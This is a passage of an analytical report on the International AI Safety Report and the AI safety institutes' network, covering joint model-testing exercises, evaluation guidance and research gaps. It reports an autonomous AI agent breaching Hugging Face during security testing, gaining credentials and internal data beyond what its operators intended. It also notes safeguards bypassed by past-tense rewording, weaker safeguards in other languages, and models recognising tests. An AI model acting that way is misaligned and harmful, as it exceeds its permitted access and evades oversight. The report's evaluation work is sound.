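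The two publications cover many of the same risks, but the Trends Report gives only the institute's own findings. The Trends Report is the better source for a government that wants the latest figures, while the International AI Safety Report is more useful for judging whether other evidence supports those figures.

### The Hugging Face breach

The delay matters most when an event makes one of the Report's statements outdated. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world. Their references include Anthropic's November 2025 account of a case that came close, an espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work but human operators still made important decisions.

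In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the intrusion was "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent accessed a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face detected and contained it, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

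*OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the agent breached Hugging Face during security testing, and that OpenAI published its own explanation in August. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the agent got in by two separate routes and then moved from one part of the company's systems to another.

This may not have been the kind of cyberattack described in the Report. It happened in the real world, because the agent entered systems that Hugging Face was using to run its service. It was also fully autonomous on the company's account, although people had set up the test that led to it. But Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks as a form of malicious use, and nobody seems to have intended to harm Hugging Face.

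The breach does not fit the Report's description of loss of control either, because that term covers situations with no clear path to regaining control, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. The breach was probably closest to what the Report calls a malfunction, in which an AI system causes harm that its operator did not intend.

The Report's statement was correct about what people had reported by late 2025, but it is no longer a safe guide to what AI can do. The breach showed that an agent could carry out an intrusion against a working company without a person directing each step, and a criminal could use the same abilities on purpose. UK AISI's rising cyber scores had suggested this was becoming possible, but success on separate test tasks could not show whether an agent could complete a whole intrusion against a company that was defending itself.

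The breach also matters for the institutes' work because they test agents with similar abilities. UK AISI's toolkit for isolating agents during tests, which the 2026 edition cites, addresses this kind of danger. If a future edition covers the breach, it will have to rely mainly on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both reviewed the 2026 edition.

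## The institutes' joint research agenda and the Report's place in it

The Report says that current ways of testing AI are unreliable. The Network's members agree, and have put most of their joint effort into improving them. But there is little sign that the Report sets their agenda. Their mission statement, 2026 list of open questions and first guidance document do not mention it, and the members have left several of the research gaps it identifies to others.

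### What the members set out to do

The *Mission Statement* (2024) of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes sets four priorities, which are research, testing, interpreting results and inclusion. Members have made the most progress on testing. They published the results of three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and guidance for other evaluators in July 2026. For research, NIST announced more than $11 million at the Network's launch for work on synthetic (AI-generated) content. On inclusion, members have added more languages to their tests, but the Network still has its original ten members. They seem to have done the least on interpreting results, which their guidance does not cover.

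### Three joint testing exercises

The members designed these exercises to compare methods, so the results say more about testing than about the safety of any model.

| Results published | Systems | Tasks | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, Japan, UK |
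| July 2025 | Unnamed models acting as agents | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, UK |

The first exercise showed that testers can easily get different results from the same model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the US team measured 96.4% accuracy on the mathematics problems, the UK team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%. The teams compared their code and records, and traced the differences to how their software read the model's answers and to limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

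In the reading test, the UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. This time the gap arose because the US team had chosen to tell the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions. A score therefore partly measures the tester's effort, so comparing scores from different institutes, as the Report may need to do, requires knowing how each team ran its test.

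For the second exercise, members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models warned the user but still gave some of the harmful instructions. The main results come from a single run in each language, and in most languages only a few people checked the responses, so small differences between languages mean little.

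An AI model graded the responses first, and human reviewers then checked its grading. The reviewers found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Having learned from the first exercise, the members also agreed on prompts for the hacking tests in advance, which made the results quicker to review.

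The third exercise tested agents. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file of tweets to post, one of which included a password.

The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. These figures are hard to compare with those from the previous exercise, where some results reached 99%. Seah and colleagues also failed an agent for refusing a harmless task and, in some cases, for being unable to use its tools, so the low pass rates partly reflect a lack of skill.

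Two AI models also judged the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. Relying on them alone would probably have made the agents look safer than they were.

In the hacking tests, faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have made them look less capable. The United States, which helped to lead the first exercise, is not listed as a participant in the third.

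### Why "safety" left the name

At a meeting hosted by the United States in San Diego in December 2025, members confirmed the Network's new name and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflects the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also linked the work to public trust, which it considers vital for AI adoption.

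Other coverage noted the removal of "safety" from the network's name, including MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* reported that the British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name that February to signal a focus on national security. The US institute had also dropped "Safety" from its name.

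The American account is more openly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that US CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that the consensus reached in San Diego reflects much of US CAISI's work.

The new name describes the joint exercises well, since the members had said from the start that they were studying methods. But their stated purpose has also changed. In 2024 it was to help governments understand the risks of AI and to suggest solutions, and by 2026 it was to "build trust and support confident adoption". The members do not seem to have published a record of their discussions, so it is unclear whether any government pressed for the change.

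### The first guidance document

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions from the San Diego meeting. They met again in Seoul that July, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document around the same time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for businesses or governments.

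The advice is that evaluators should start by deciding why they are running a test, defining exactly what they want to measure, and checking that the test measures it. A multiple-choice biology test, for instance, may be weak evidence of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

To keep results comparable, the members say evaluators should always score different models by the same criteria. Evaluators may use different prompts for each model if they want to find its best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. Both the British and the American approach to the 2024 reading test could therefore be correct, depending on the purpose.

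Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities, for example by improving the prompts. The danger is that evaluators adjust their method until it fits the particular test questions, and so overestimate the model. The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three separate sets:

1. a handful of questions for early experiments
2. about 70% to 80% for improving prompts and settings
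3. about 20% to 30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at before then

This protection makes the final score less precise. If a test has 200 questions, only about 50 remain for the final score. A score of 80% on those 50 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 points if all 200 counted. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with very large tests can use a smaller share for tuning.

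Evaluators should also keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider, the code and all settings, including those they tried and rejected. These records let others repeat the test and help evaluators spot cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, tests of how models tend to behave, and most problems specific to testing agents. The AI Security Institute expects agents to receive particular attention in the next documents.

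### The evaluation gap and other open questions

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three main reasons:

- Many tests do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. Models can sometimes find the right multiple-choice answer through a shortcut.
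- Good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.
- Testers cannot foresee every failure. Researchers have bypassed safeguards simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the Network's five questions, which are more practical. Members asked whether evaluators should start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm, what they should prioritise, what they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. The table compares the Report's gaps with the members' joint work and the papers that followed.

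| Gap in the 2026 edition | Work by Network members | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests may not measure what they should | Guidance on objectives and choosing tests | Good |
| Scores predict real-world behaviour poorly | Singapore's paper on testing whole systems | Partial |
| Models can recognise tests | Guidance on reading records and reporting signs of awareness | Partial |
| Outsiders lack information that developers hold | Canada's paper on what evaluators should share | Limited |
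| Independent researchers lack resources | France's paper on priorities | Limited |
| Risks may differ between regions | Tests in several languages | Partial |
| Strength of safeguards in real use is uncertain | Second and third joint exercises | Limited |
| Severity and frequency of harm are uncertain | None found | None |
| Companies may not keep voluntary commitments | None found | None |
| Effects on labour markets and human autonomy | None found | None |

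The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) comes closest to addressing the evaluation gap. An AI system is the finished product, including the filters, data and tools around a model. A model that invents facts might get a historical date wrong, while a customer-service system built on it might invent a refund policy or pay the wrong refund. The institute advises evaluators to recreate the conditions of real use and to keep monitoring the system after release. This advice is sensible, but the institute did not test whether realistic conditions make predictions more accurate, so the paper does not provide the evidence that the Report lacks.

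The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be open about their methods, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, but withhold dangerous details and some test questions. Developers could train models on the questions if they were all published. These recommendations address only part of the problem that Bengio and colleagues describe, which is mainly that companies do not disclose their training data or internal safety findings. Evaluators cannot share this information unless companies reveal it.

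According to the AI Security Institute, the French paper advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with quick tests. This advice would help them spend a small budget well but would not give them better access to models or computing power. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also lists a post by the EU AI Office in the same series.

It makes sense for the Network to leave out AI's effects on labour markets and human autonomy, because understanding them requires employment data and long-term studies of users, which model testing cannot replace. The joint exercises have also not covered biological weapons or loss of control, which are central to the Report. Members may prefer to study these subjects alone or in smaller groups because the test material is sensitive.

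### Whether the Report steers the agenda

If an institute cited the Report as its reason for a piece of work, that would be a clear sign of the Report's influence. The Network's own exercises have influenced work in this way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a joint test of data leaks because the Network's third exercise had shown that agents could mishandle sensitive data even during harmless tasks.

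The Report has no comparable role in the Network's main documents. It is not among the 27 works in the 2026 guidance's bibliography, and the members say they built most notably on draft guidance from NIST. The Singapore and Canadian papers do not cite the Report either, although the Singapore paper ends with a list of "evidence gaps", a term the Report also uses.

The timing also makes it less likely that the latest (2026) edition directly influenced the Network's open questions, which came out of a meeting two months before that edition appeared. UK AISI staff in the Secretariat could have seen drafts, but there is no evidence that they used them to shape the questions.

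The best evidence of a link between the Report and the institutes' work comes from Canada. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*, the two governments expected their institutes to "jointly advance" future reports on AI risk, and gave the Report as an example. This would make the institutes contributors to the Report, but it wouldn't show that the Report guides their research. The news outlet The Logic did report that Canada's institute hoped to fill some of the gaps the Report had identified. The institute's plans included research on how developers, users and regulators could share information about weaknesses in AI systems. However, these examples concern individual institutes rather than the Network's shared agenda.

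The Report's writers have a clearer influence through their other research. At least seven of the 27 works in the Network's bibliography have Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani or Patricia Paskov, all from the 2026 edition's writing group, as an author. Kapoor co-wrote the paper on analysing test records that the guidance describes as joint work by UK AISI and US CAISI. The Report and the Network may therefore have similar concerns because members of the same small research community work on both.

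The leaders also have direct contact. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Bengio and UK AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, took part in a discussion of the Report in February 2026. At the same event, Teo said that Singapore hoped to update priorities for safety research at a scientific meeting later that year (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that this meeting attracted more than 100 scientists, researchers and AI labs from 13 countries.

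In a passage on voluntary governance initiatives, the Report mentions the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda in which scientists from several countries set priorities for assessing, developing and controlling AI. The passage does not mention the Network. This is probably weak evidence of how Bengio and colleagues view the Network, because the passage covers published guidance and the Network had not yet produced its first best-practice document.

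### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

The institutes could also influence the Report. The 2026 edition's focus on "emerging risks" brought it closer to the work of UK AISI, which describes its mission as understanding the safety of frontier AI and considers knowledge of national security a particular strength of government evaluators.

Bengio and colleagues give different reasons for the change. They wanted to complement the UN panel, and they argue that a careful review is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest and policymakers must act before the evidence is complete. They also cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had already singled out misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as risks of frontier AI. The British institute grew out of the summit that produced the declaration, so a common origin could explain much of the resemblance.

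The match is also incomplete. The Report kept labour markets and human autonomy, which are outside the Network's joint work, and dropped bias and privacy, which the UK had included in its institute's first testing plans. Bengio writes that the decision followed "extensive consultation", but the edition's account of its scope does not include the names of those he consulted. Without that information, the similarity is not good evidence that UK AISI influenced the choice.
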